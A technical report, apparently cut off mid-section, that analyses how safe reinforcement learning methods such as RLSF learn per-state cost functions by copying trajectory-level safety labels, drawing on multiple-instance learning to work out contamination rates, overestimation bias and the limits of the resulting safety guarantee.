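# Learning state-level costs and rewards from trajectory-level labels by noisy-label classification

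## The problem: one label for a trajectory, a cost for every state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should do its task well and also keep harmful events rare. People have to tell it which events are harmful, and they find it much easier to judge a whole stretch of behaviour than every moment of it.

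Suppose a rater watches a recording of a simulated car that makes 500 decisions, one per time step, and labels the whole recording "unsafe". Perhaps the car cut in front of a truck at step 212 and drove safely otherwise. The label doesn't show which step was unsafe, but the algorithm that trains the car works best with a number for each step. Several families of methods try to derive these 500 numbers from the one label. The simplest copies the label to every step and trains an ordinary classifier on all of them, including the steps where the label is wrong.

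### Trajectories, costs and the constraint

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the first step of an episode to the last. A segment is a contiguous piece of a trajectory that receives one label, and it can be as short as a single step or as long as the whole trajectory. Whether a situation is dangerous usually depends on what the agent does in it, so from here on "state" means a state together with the action, except where a method uses only the state.

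A reward function r gives every state a number for progress on the task, and a cost function c gives every state a number for harm. In the simplest version, c(s) is 0 for a safe state and 1 for an unsafe one, so the total cost of a trajectory is the number of unsafe steps in it.

The usual framework for combining the two is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.) In the form that Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, write out, the agent looks for the policy that solves

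maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ)] ≤ b.

E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, b is the cost limit, or budget, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. With γ = 1, both sums are plain totals. The constraint requires someone to set a limit on harm. Subtracting a penalty from the reward would instead require them to decide how many minutes saved are worth one near-collision.

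The limit applies to the average over trajectories, so a policy can count as safe in this framework even if a rater rejects half of its trajectories. For example, a policy exactly meets a limit of 25 if half of its trajectories have no unsafe steps and the other half have 50 each.

### Why raters label segments

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning come with a cost function built in, but Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, say the real difficulty is writing that function in the first place. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its reward is easy to define, for instance as the time it takes to reach the destination, but its cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, and account for every vehicle and pedestrian nearby. Even a good cost function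 could take a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. Low and colleagues add that the right cost depends on context. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but leaving the lane at low speed to avoid a pothole may be fine, while the same deviation at high speed on a clear road is not.

A rater can often recognise unacceptable driving without being able to write the formula. The number of judgements the rater must make depends on how much of the drive each label covers. Labelling each step of the 500-step drive takes 500 judgements, labelling segments of 20 steps takes 25, and labelling the whole drive takes one. Whole-trajectory labels also reduce the number of judgements needed for a full data set. Haroon and Fleming use 200 yes-or-no judgements for calibration, one for each sampled trajectory, where competing methods need a cost value at every step of every trajectory.

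The form of the question matters too. Chirra and colleagues show the rater the entire trajectory, then ask the rater to classify each segment as safe or unsafe. They prefer yes-or-no answers because people find them more intuitive than numeric scores, and they cite earlier evidence that people are less consistent when giving numbers. However, most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulated raters. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, a script with access to the true cost function supplied the labels. In the driving tasks it labelled single steps, so those tasks do not test whether one label for a whole drive is enough.

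### Why policy training wants a cost for each step

The constraint limits a sum of costs over time steps, and the standard algorithms for solving it need the cost at each step. A common choice is PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the policy-training algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with an adjustable penalty weight λ. It trains the policy on roughly r(s) − λc(s), raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost falls below.

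Such an algorithm can run on a single penalty at the end of a bad drive, but it then has to work out over many drives which of the 500 actions raised the risk, because the faultless driving at step 40 is penalised along with the cut-in at step 212. This is the credit assignment problem. A cost for each state puts the penalty next to the action that caused it. It also applies to trajectories that no rater has seen, which matters because the policy changes during training and soon behaves differently from the labelled examples. Low and colleagues also favour per-step costs that add up because any standard solver for constrained problems can use them.

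### Classifying states

If someone had labelled every state, learning the cost function would be a routine case of binary classification, the task of sorting inputs into two classes on the strength of labelled examples. A network takes a state and outputs p, its estimated probability that the state is safe. Training adjusts the network to make a loss small, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. For a state with label y, where y = 1 means safe and y = 0 means unsafe, it equals

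−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a state labelled "safe", the loss is about 0.11 if the estimate is p = 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is p = 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Minimising the total loss over all examples is the same as choosing the network that makes the observed labels most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. If the same state appears 100 times, labelled "safe" 70 times and "unsafe" 30 times, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7. Training therefore still works when labels contradict each other, because the estimate moves towards the frequency of each label.

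A decision threshold then converts the probability p into a cost. Chirra and colleagues set the threshold at 1/2, so a state gets cost 1 if p is below 1/2 and cost 0 otherwise.

Nobody has labelled every state, so Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method from Chirra and colleagues, gives each state the label of its segment. Whether this is sensible depends on what the rater meant by "unsafe".

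### Two rules for calling a trajectory unsafe

Under the any-violation rule, a segment is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. Under the over-budget rule, a trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the limit b. Chirra and colleagues use the any-violation rule. Haroon and Fleming use the over-budget rule, as do Low and colleagues in their benchmark experiments. For trajectories of five steps and a limit of 2, the rules compare as follows.

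| Costs of the five steps | Total cost | Any-violation label | Over-budget label (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | safe | safe |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | unsafe | safe |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | unsafe | unsafe |

They differ in the middle row. An any-violation label of "safe" means that the largest cost in the segment is 0, and since no cost is negative, every cost is 0. Copying "safe" to every state in such a segment therefore never produces a wrong label. The only errors come from copying "unsafe" to states that are safe, as happens to three states in the middle row.

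An over-budget label of "safe" means only that the costs add up to no more than 2. Copying it to every state in the middle row marks two unsafe states as safe, which is the most serious kind of error for a safety method. Copying "unsafe" in the bottom row still marks two safe states as unsafe, so this rule produces both kinds of error. The two rules give the same labels only when b = 0.

A trajectory labeled acceptable can still contain many unsafe steps. Low and colleagues test on 12 simulated control tasks, all with costs of 0 or 1 per step and a limit of 25 per trajectory. In the tasks with 1,000 steps per episode, up to 2.5% of the steps in an acceptable trajectory may be unsafe. Their BallRun task, in which a ball runs down an avenue between safety boundaries, lasts only 100 steps, so up to a quarter of an acceptable trajectory may be unsafe. An advantage of the over-budget rule is that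 an "unsafe" label on a full BallRun trajectory implies at least 26 unsafe steps, whereas an any-violation label would imply only one.

Chirra and colleagues chose their rule for consistency, because raters who count violations or decide for themselves how much is too much are more likely to contradict one another. Low and colleagues want the labels to capture that judgement, because in many settings some undesirable behaviour is tolerable and nobody knows the limit in advance. A rater who calls a drive "unsafe" without having been given further instructions could be following either rule. The guarantee for safe segments also assumes an attentive rater. If the rater overlooks one near-miss in a 500-step drive and labels it "safe", the label is wrong for at least one state.

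### Bags of instances

The any-violation rule is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s as multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to sets of instances, called bags, and not to the individual instances. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, define the classical version by the logical OR, so a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. With "unsafe" as the positive class, a segment is a bag, its states are the instances, and the any-violation label is the OR of the states' labels.

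The name comes from Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*. They explain the problem with a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over their key chains, each with one key that works, but will not say which key it is. Their application was drug design. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and it is active if at least one of them fits the binding site on a larger molecule. A measurement shows whether the molecule is active, but not which shape fits. If the molecule is inactive, none of its shapes fits, just as no state in a safe segment is unsafe.

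Dietterich and colleagues also, in effect, copied labels when they trained a neural network and a decision-tree program to predict musk odour, treating every shape of a musk molecule as a positive example. On the first data set, with 92 molecules and 476 shapes, the neural network classified 75.0% of the molecules correctly and the decision-tree program 68.5%, compared with 92.4% for an algorithm that searched for the shapes responsible for the odour. On the second, with 102 molecules and 6,598 shapes, the figures were 67.7% and 58.8%, compared with 89.2%. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 61.8% on the second data set.

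The gap can't be attributed to copying alone, because the winning algorithm also described active molecules by upper and lower bounds on each measurement, a form that suited the data. Another algorithm that used such bounds but ignored the multiple-instance structure reached 90.2% on the first data set, but only 75.5% on the second.

The scores also measure accuracy on molecules rather than shapes, which matters for safety. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes classifying bags from classifying instances and shows how much accuracy on the two can differ. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the instances in each negative bag gets every one of those bags wrong, even though it is right about 99% of their instances. In a positive bag, a classifier only has to find one positive instance to get the bag right, however it labels the rest. Policy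 training needs costs for individual steps, and a method that predicts a rater's verdicts perfectly may still assign those costs to the wrong steps.

Sometimes bag labels are not enough to identify the positive instances. Sabato and Tishby give the example of a data set in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. Every bag is then labelled positive, so no method can distinguish the two kinds of instance using the labels alone. A car that does something unsafe on every drive produces this kind of data. Theorems about when bag labels are enough need further assumptions, such as that the instances in a bag are independent of one another, and consecutive moments of a drive are not independent.

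Keeler, Rumelhart and Leow set an encouraging precedent in *Integrated Segmentation and Recognition of Hand-Printed Numerals*. They used cross-entropy to train a neural network on labels that listed which digits an image contained but not where they were. The trained network identified about 81% of new digit pairs correctly, and sharp peaks of activity appeared inside it above the positions of the digits, so it had learned to locate them without position labels. The loss combined the evidence from all positions before comparing it with the label, rather than copying the label to each position.

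The over-budget rule also has a counterpart in this literature. Carbonneau and colleagues use "collective assumption" for any rule in which a bag's label depends on more than one instance. Their example is a traffic jam, which a detector can't identify by finding a single car. Methods built for the OR rule can fail on such data, and so can a cost learner built for that rule when it receives over-budget labels.

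The next sections derive the copying method and analyze how the wrong labels affect the learned cost. Later sections cover two kinds of remedy: choosing the segments and trajectories well, and correcting the classifier for label noise. The report then covers losses that fit the trajectory label directly, learning from comparisons and graded ratings, and the closely related problem of scoring a language model's reasoning steps when only the final answer has a label. The experimental results follow, first for policies trained on learned costs and then for checks on the costs themselves and their use in selecting trajectories. The conclusion discusses when copying is good enough.

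## The surrogate objective: copying a segment's label to its states

Chirra and colleagues derived a loss from the probability that a rater who follows the any-violation rule calls a segment safe. One term of that loss proved hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a simpler one. Minimising the new loss amounts to copying each segment's label to its states.

### The likelihood of a segment's label

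Take a segment of k states, s₁ to sₖ, and write pₜ for the network's estimate of the probability that state sₜ is safe. Under the any-violation rule a segment is safe only if all its states are safe, so the estimated probability that the segment is safe is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Chirra and colleagues assume that each state is either safe or unsafe. For the true cost function, every p is therefore 0 or 1, and a single 0 makes the product 0. For estimates between 0 and 1, multiplying treats the states as independent. For example, a segment of two states with p = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gets P = 0.72.

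The formula fits only the any-violation rule. With over-budget labels, it would give a probability of 0 to any safe trajectory that contains an unsafe state.

The likelihood loss is the cross-entropy between P and the rater's label y, again 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe:

L_lik = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)],

averaged over all labelled segments. (Chirra and colleagues print their losses without the minus sign, but they minimise them, so the sign has to be there.)

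For a safe segment, only the first term remains. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss is −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₖ. Each state contributes the term it would contribute if the rater had labelled it "safe" directly.

For an unsafe segment the loss is −log(1 − P), which doesn't split into one term per state, because how strongly the label suggests that one state is unsafe depends on the estimates for all the others. For example, if the network already gives the cut-in at step 212 a p near 0, that state explains the "unsafe" label and the other 499 states can all be safe.

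### Why the unsafe term is hard to optimise

Training changes each estimate according to the slope of the loss, also called the gradient. Changing pₜ slightly changes P at the rate P/pₜ, so for an unsafe segment the size of the slope with respect to pₜ is

P / (pₜ(1 − P)).

The table gives its value for an unsafe segment of 500 states when the network outputs the same p for all of them.

| p for every state | P | Slope |
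|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ |
| 0.9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.999999 | 0.9995 | 2,000 |

An untrained network typically outputs values around 0.5, so it predicts "unsafe" for any 500-step segment with near certainty. The loss on an unsafe segment is therefore practically 0 and its slope vanishes, even though the network has not learned which state is dangerous. In single precision, a common number format for training networks, the product of 150 factors of 0.5 rounds to exactly 0. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying keeps the product P representable, but the slope is still far too small to train the network.

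Therefore, in a data set with both kinds of segment, the unsafe ones contribute almost nothing until the safe ones have raised the estimates to about 0.99. The slope grows more than two-hundredfold between 0.99 and 0.999. It grows without limit as P approaches 1, and if P rounds to 1, the calculation involves the logarithm of 0.

An exploding slope is easier to avoid than a vanishing one. Networks usually compute p from an unrestricted score z with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope with respect to z is then P(1 − pₜ)/(1 − P), which never exceeds 1 because P can't be larger than pₜ. This slope won't explode if the code computes the expression carefully, but at p = 0.5 it is as negligible as before.

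Chirra and colleagues checked the problem in a small experiment with whole-trajectory labels. They took a few optimisation steps on the likelihood loss and plotted the norm (overall size) of the gradient. The norm was large and then quickly vanished or exploded, while the gradients of their replacement loss stayed stable enough for training to converge. This is decent evidence that a straightforward implementation fails, but not that every implementation would. Low and colleagues later trained on a product of per-step probabilities in tasks of up to 1,000 steps, keeping the logarithm of each factor above −7 for stability.

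The product has another weakness, which speech researchers found before RLSF existed. In multiple-instance learning it is called "noisy-or", and the classes are reversed: the probability that a bag is positive is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that its instances are negative. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) used it to train a speech recogniser on 206 hours of recordings, with labels that listed which phonemes, or speech sounds, occurred in each utterance but not when. The noisy-or system had a phoneme error rate of 91.5% on the test set, compared with 40.7% for a system that scored each utterance by its single highest frame and 14.9% for one trained on the phonemes in their correct order.

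Wang and colleagues attributed part of the failure to the accumulation of small probabilities. In a 130-frame utterance, the network gave one phoneme a probability of about 0.02 in every frame. Noisy-or combined these into a 93% chance that the phoneme was present. This already nearly matched the label, so training did little to raise the probability in the frames where the sound occurred. They concluded that this problem limits noisy-or to small bags.

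In the safety setting, the same example is an unsafe segment of 130 states, each with p = 0.98. P is about 0.07 and the likelihood loss is only about 0.075, so the network predicts the rater's label for the segment well. Yet with a threshold of 1/2, it assigns cost 0 to every state, including the unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues saw the same split when they trained networks to recognise sounds such as train horns. Noisy-or named the sounds in a recording about as well as the highest-frame method. It scored 49.6 on F1, a measure that combines missed events and false alarms, and the highest-frame method scored 50.1. Noisy-or was clearly worse at locating the sounds, even after the researchers tuned its decision thresholds on the test data.

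### From "at least one" to "every"

The awkward quantity is 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ, the estimated probability that at least one state in the segment is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues replace it with

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ),

which is the estimated probability that every state in the segment is unsafe. In the two-state segment with p = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the first quantity is 0.28 and the second 0.02.

As a reading of the rater's label this is plainly false. A driver who cuts in once has not driven dangerously for 500 steps. But the new expression is a product, so its logarithm splits into a sum, and the loss for a segment becomes

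L_sur = −Σₜ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)].

This is ordinary cross-entropy for each state, with the segment's label y in place of the state's own label. Chirra and colleagues call it a surrogate loss, a general term for a loss that people minimise instead of the one they want because it is easier to optimise. It differs from the likelihood loss only on unsafe segments.

Each term in the sum involves only one state, so training no longer requires tracking which states came from the same segment. The full RLSF loop runs as follows.

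1. Run the current policy and choose some of its trajectories for the rater.
2. Cut each chosen trajectory into segments of k steps and ask the rater to label them.
3. Store every state in a common buffer together with its segment's label.
4. Draw random batches of states from the buffer and train the classifier on them with cross-entropy.
5. Use the classifier and the threshold of 1/2 to give each state in the latest trajectories a cost, update the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, and return to step 1.

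Copying produces many training examples. In Point Circle, one of Chirra and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot circles a central point while staying between two boundaries, and each 500-step episode is a single segment. One run used labels for about 890 trajectories, which gave about 445,000 labelled states. That count is somewhat misleading because all the safety information still comes from about 890 yes-or-no labels.

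The surrogate loss also changes which states in an unsafe segment receive the largest corrections. Under the likelihood loss, the slope with respect to the score z is proportional to 1 − pₜ, so the correction is largest for states with a low p. Under the surrogate loss, the slope is pₜ, so the correction is largest for the states that look safest. Suppose an unsafe segment contains one hazard with p = 0.01 and 99 safe states with p = 0.999. The hazard's slope is 990 times that of each safe state under the likelihood loss, but only about one hundredth of it under the surrogate.

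The surrogate therefore does no credit assignment within a segment, so all of it has to come from differences between segments. A safe state can also appear in safe segments, where the same loss raises its p again. A hazardous state gets no such increase if the rater is attentive, because the rater never labels a segment containing a hazard as safe.

### An upper bound, and how loose it is

Chirra and colleagues use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss. There is also a shorter proof.

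Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by further factors can only make a product smaller. Hence (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ) is at most 1 − p₁. For the same reason p₁p₂…pₖ is at most p₁, so 1 − p₁ is at most 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ. Joining the two steps gives

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ) ≤ 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ.

The probability that all the states are unsafe can't exceed the probability that at least one is. Taking the negative logarithm reverses this inequality, so the surrogate loss is at least as large as the likelihood loss on every unsafe segment. The two losses are equal on safe segments, so averaging over all segments gives the result for the whole data set.

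A small surrogate loss thus guarantees a small likelihood loss, but the surrogate loss is rarely small. The two losses are equal for one-step segments. For a longer unsafe segment with a finite surrogate loss, they are equal only if p is 0 for every state, meaning the network marks the whole segment as unsafe.

The two losses can be far apart, as in the 100-step segment with one hazard. The product P is 0.01 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.0091, so the likelihood loss is about 0.009. In the surrogate loss, each of the 99 safe states contributes −log(0.001), or about 6.9, and the total is about 684. The surrogate is therefore a very loose upper bound on the likelihood loss for this segment.

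A loose bound could still rank cost functions in the right order. We can test this by adding one safe segment of 100 states and comparing three candidate cost functions on the two segments together.

| Candidate | p for safe states | p for the hazard | Likelihood loss | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly correct | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 684 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69 | 139 |
| Everything unsafe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 461 | 462 |

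The likelihood loss ranks the nearly correct candidate first by a wide margin, but the surrogate loss ranks it last, behind a candidate that has learned nothing and one that marks every state as unsafe.

RLSF can still recover the correct costs here because it uses only whether each probability is above or below 1/2. The nearly correct candidate has a high surrogate loss because it is confident about safe states that carry 99 copied "unsafe" labels. If the network gives all safe states the same p, the surrogate loss is lowest when p is 100/199, or about 0.503, since the safe states appear 100 times in the safe segment and 99 times in the unsafe one. The hazard's p goes to 0. A threshold of 1/2 then gives every state the correct cost, though the safe states are barely above it.

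So the upper bound does little to justify the method. The justification depends on where the surrogate loss has its minimum, and on which side of 1/2 that minimum puts each state.

### Where the minimum lies

Suppose first that the classifier can choose p freely for each state, as if it kept a table. Let d_g be the frequency with which a state appears in safe segments and d_b the frequency with which it appears in unsafe ones (the letters are for "good" and "bad"). The part of the surrogate loss that depends on this state is

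−d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p).

Its derivative is −d_g/p + d_b/(1 − p). Setting this to 0 gives d_g(1 − p) = d_b p, and hence

p* = d_g / (d_g + d_b).

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. A state gets cost 1 exactly when p* is below 1/2, meaning the state appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The formula is undefined for a state that never appears in the labelled data, and Chirra and colleagues assume for their analysis that every state appears there.

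The classifier was supposed to estimate the probability that a state is safe, but p* is the share of a state's appearances that fall in safe segments. The two agree for an unsafe state, because d_g is 0 under the any-violation rule and so p* is 0. For a safe state, p* depends on the other states in the segments where it appears.

In a small example with three states, A and B are safe and H is a hazard. A rater labels five two-step segments: AB and AA as safe, and AH, BH, and a second BH as unsafe. Counting each state's appearances gives the following result.

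| State | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | p* | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The learned cost function correctly flags the hazard H and does not flag A, but it wrongly flags B because B appears mostly just before H. Such errors always bias a policy's estimated cost upwards.

The labels contained enough information to avoid this error. The rater called AB safe, so A and B must both be safe, and H must be the unsafe state in AH. The correct answer, p = 1 for A and B and p = 0 for H, has a likelihood loss of 0 on all five segments. Its surrogate loss is infinite, because A and B have p = 1 but carry "unsafe" labels.

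At the surrogate's minimum, the surrogate loss over the five segments totals about 4.16 and the likelihood loss about 1.96. The surrogate loss does bound the likelihood loss from above, but the likelihood loss is well above the attainable value of 0. The thresholded costs also contradict the rater, who labeled AB safe, because a cost of 1 for B implies that AB is unsafe.

### How many correct labels a safe state needs

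In their conference slides, Chirra and colleagues explain that copying works because safe states receive both labels, while unsafe states receive only "unsafe". They assume that each safe state receives the label "safe" at least once, and note that only one-step segments guarantee this.

That condition is too weak for the method as they run it, with a threshold of 1/2. B satisfies the condition because one of its three labels is "safe", but it still gets cost 1. A single "safe" label lifts p* above 0, but the threshold requires at least half of a safe state's labels to be correct.

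The weaker condition would be enough for a different rule, which flags a state only if p* is exactly 0. This rule classifies all three states in the example correctly, but it is fragile. If the rater overlooks H once and labels a segment containing it safe, p* for H rises above 0 and the rule no longer flags it. With a threshold of 1/2, H is still flagged despite an occasional mistake of this kind.

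The paper makes the stronger claim that, given enough samples, the correct labels for each state will outnumber the incorrect ones. More samples alone can't ensure this. If the rater labels 5,000 segments in the same proportions as the five above, p* for B is still 1/3. The proportions have to change, either because the policy starts to reach B without going on to H, or because the segments get shorter. If the rater labels single steps, B is "safe" every time.

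In 1998, Blum and Kalai proved a similar reduction for some multiple-instance problems. As Sabato and Tishby restate it, if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of rules to any desired accuracy from individual instances with one-sided label noise (errors in one direction only), then an efficient algorithm can also learn that class from bags of instances.

This is one of the theorems that assume independent instances, but the states in a drive are not independent. If all instances are independent draws from one distribution, every safe instance has the same chance of sharing its bag with an unsafe one, so all safe instances get wrong labels at the same rate. In the example, A has a wrong label in one out of four appearances and B in two out of three. The rates are generally unequal in trajectories because the states just before a hazard appear in unsafe segments far more often than states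 elsewhere.

### From a table to a neural network

The formula for p* assumes that p can be chosen separately for each state, but RLSF uses a neural network, and its tasks have continuous states. A car, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so most states in the buffer appear only once, with one label. For each of those states, the formula gives a p* of either 0 or 1.

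A network large enough to memorise the buffer could reach that solution, but it would be useless because it would give every state in an unsafe trajectory a p of 0, including 499 harmless ones. Its surrogate loss would be 0. Since the surrogate loss is an upper bound on the likelihood loss, the likelihood loss would also be 0, which is correct because the network would reproduce every label the rater gave.

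Copying therefore works only if the network does not fit its labels perfectly. A network that gives similar outputs for similar states cannot match both the "safe" and "unsafe" labels in a region, so its output there comes close to the local share of "safe" labels. The counts d_g and d_b then describe neighbourhoods of similar states. Their width depends on the network, its inputs and the length of training, none of which appears in the formula. If they are too wide, one can contain both a hazard and the safe states around it, which raises the hazard's p above 0 even though the rater made no mistake. Unsafe states always get cost 1 in the table, but with a network this holds only to the extent that it separates the hazard from nearby safe states.

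## What wrong labels do to the learned cost

With any-violation labels and a rater who makes no mistakes, copying the trajectory's label to each state mislabels only safe states. Whether these errors change the learned cost depends on how often each safe state is mislabeled.

### The contamination rate

The contamination rate of a safe state s, written ρ(s), is the share of its appearances that fall in truly unsafe segments. A safe state that appears 100 times, 30 of them in unsafe segments, has ρ = 0.3. Since p* is the share of a state's appearances in segments labelled safe,

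- p*(s) = 0 if s is unsafe,
- p*(s) = 1 − ρ(s) if s is safe.

With its threshold of 1/2, RLSF therefore wrongly gives cost 1 to each safe state with ρ above 1/2. (State B in the three-state example had ρ = 2/3.)

The rate is easiest to calculate when the states in a segment are independent. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being unsafe. A given safe state is then in a safe segment only if the other k − 1 states are all safe, which has probability 0.99^(k−1). Hence

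ρ = 1 − 0.99^(k−1).

Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, derive the same expression for an arbitrary share of safe instances.

| Segment length k | ρ | p* of safe states | Learned cost of safe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

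With segments of 70 steps, ρ is 0.5002, just above the threshold. The learned cost is correct for every state with 69-step segments, but with 70-step segments it is 1 everywhere and therefore useless. The change is this abrupt only because all safe states have the same ρ here. In real tasks ρ varies from state to state, so the cost function gets worse gradually as segments get longer.

Segments become too long once they contain about 0.7 unsafe states on average. If one state in ten is unsafe, 8-step segments are already too long, but if one in a thousand is unsafe, segments can be up to 693 steps long.

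### A good ranking with a bad threshold

At length 100, the threshold of 1/2 gives every safe state the wrong cost, because safe states have p* = 0.37 and unsafe ones have p* = 0. Any threshold between 0 and 0.37 would separate the classifier's outputs for the two groups perfectly.

Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, had already proved a general version of this, without assuming that instances are independent. They require every safe state to have at least a share g of its appearances in safe segments, so that no ρ exceeds 1 − g. If the learned p is within g/2 of p* everywhere, all unsafe states are below g/2 and all safe ones are above it. Ordinary supervised training on copied labels, with a squared-error loss, gets close enough to this given enough data. They measure success by AUC, which here is the probability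 that the classifier ranks a random unsafe state as more dangerous than a random safe one. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't require a threshold.

Their experiments show that a classifier can rank points well and still classify them poorly. In one experiment, they drew points from two overlapping clouds, divided them into two classes with a straight line, and flipped the labels of one class at random. When 90% of that class had wrong labels, a standard linear classifier could reach an AUC of 0.95 with enough data. Its accuracy stayed below 50.2% however much data it received, which is about what it would have scored by assigning every point to the class whose labels were not flipped.

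Doran and Ray also trained on photographs labeled with the object they showed but not with which part of the image contained it. Across 12 pairs of objects, copying did poorly on accuracy compared with four methods built for multiple-instance learning, but its AUC was as good as the best of theirs.

This is encouraging for copying, but the amount of data needed grows quickly as g shrinks. In the 1% example with 500-step segments, g is below 0.007. The classifier would have to distinguish an output of 0 from one of 0.007, which is hard for a neural network trained on a few thousand labels. A later section covers remedies, including changing the threshold.

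### The bias and the safety guarantee

What matters to policy training is the total cost of a policy, and Chirra and colleagues work out how much copying inflates it. Write c for the true cost and c* for the learned one, at the exact minimum of the surrogate loss and with the threshold of 1/2. For any fixed policy π,

E_π[Σₜ γᵗ c*(sₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ)] = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ is safe and ρ(sₜ) > 1/2}],

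where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The proof is short. Unsafe states cost 1 under both functions and cancel, which leaves the safe states that c* gets wrong. This difference is the overestimation bias. Without discounting, it is the average number of steps per trajectory that the policy spends in safe states with ρ above 1/2.

The contamination rates come from the labelled data, but the average is over the trajectories of π, so the same cost function can be exact for one policy and far off for another. Suppose a driving policy spends 10 steps per trip in unsafe states and another 30 in safe states with high contamination, such as following a truck at a legal distance. Its true cost is 10 and its learned cost is 40. With a limit of 25, training would penalise this policy even though its true cost is well within the limit. The learned cost would have no bias for a policy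 that takes an empty road and never follows a truck.

Because the bias can't be negative, a policy whose learned cost is at most b also has a true cost of at most b. Chirra and colleagues therefore guarantee that any policy that is safe under the learned cost is truly safe.

The guarantee is that every policy meeting the limit on learned cost is safe. Safe policies may not meet the limit, so the guarantee can hold and still be useless. In the independent example with 100-step segments, every state has a learned cost of 1, so a 500-step trip always has a learned cost of 500. No policy meets a limit of 25, so the guarantee is true only because it applies to no policy.

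In practice, the bias seems to depend heavily on the task. Chirra and colleagues plotted the learned cost against the true cost for Point Circle, with one label per 500-step episode, and found only a slight overestimate. The bias was considerably higher when they used long segments in Point Goal, where a robot must reach a target among small obstacles, and the policy performed much worse. The robot touches each obstacle only briefly, so a long segment contains a few unsafe steps and many safe ones that get the same label.

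Comparing the learned cost with the rater's labels is a weak test for this bias, because marking a safe state as unsafe never contradicts the label of an unsafe segment. A safe state with ρ = 0.9 appears in an unsafe segment nine times out of ten, so its wrong cost can contradict the label in at most one appearance out of ten.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on p* being 0 for every unsafe state. This requires the rater to miss no violations, the labelled data to cover every state the policy can reach, and the classifier to reach the exact minimum of the loss. If any of these conditions fails, an unsafe state can get cost 0, and the learned cost of a policy can fall below its true cost.

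Coverage is the hardest of these to ensure. For a state that the rater has never seen, p* is undefined, but the network still outputs a number, extrapolated from labelled states it treats as similar. If no labelled drive included a cyclist, passing one too closely may not get a p below 1/2. Training favours behaviour with high reward and low learned cost, so it may even steer the policy towards unlabelled hazards, which can have both. RLSF reduces the danger by collecting new labels as the policy changes, but the policy still visits new states before the rater sees them. Chirra and colleagues found that their classifier predicted segment labels less accurately on trajectories with unfamiliar states.

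The exact minimum fails because a network gives similar outputs for similar states, as noted at the end of the previous section. Suppose it can't distinguish a hazard from the safe states around it and gives them all the same p. If the hazard accounts for 5% of these states' appearances and the safe states have ρ = 0.3, the shared value is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The hazard then gets cost 0, even though the rater labelled every segment correctly. With more contamination, at ρ = 0.5, the shared value drops to 0.475 and the hazard correctly gets cost 1, but so do the safe states around it.

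Sampling error, by contrast, does not break the guarantee as long as the classifier estimates each state separately, as a table does. An unsafe state that appears only once, in a correctly labelled segment, still has p* = 0. Only the estimates for safe states vary with the sample.

### When the rater makes mistakes

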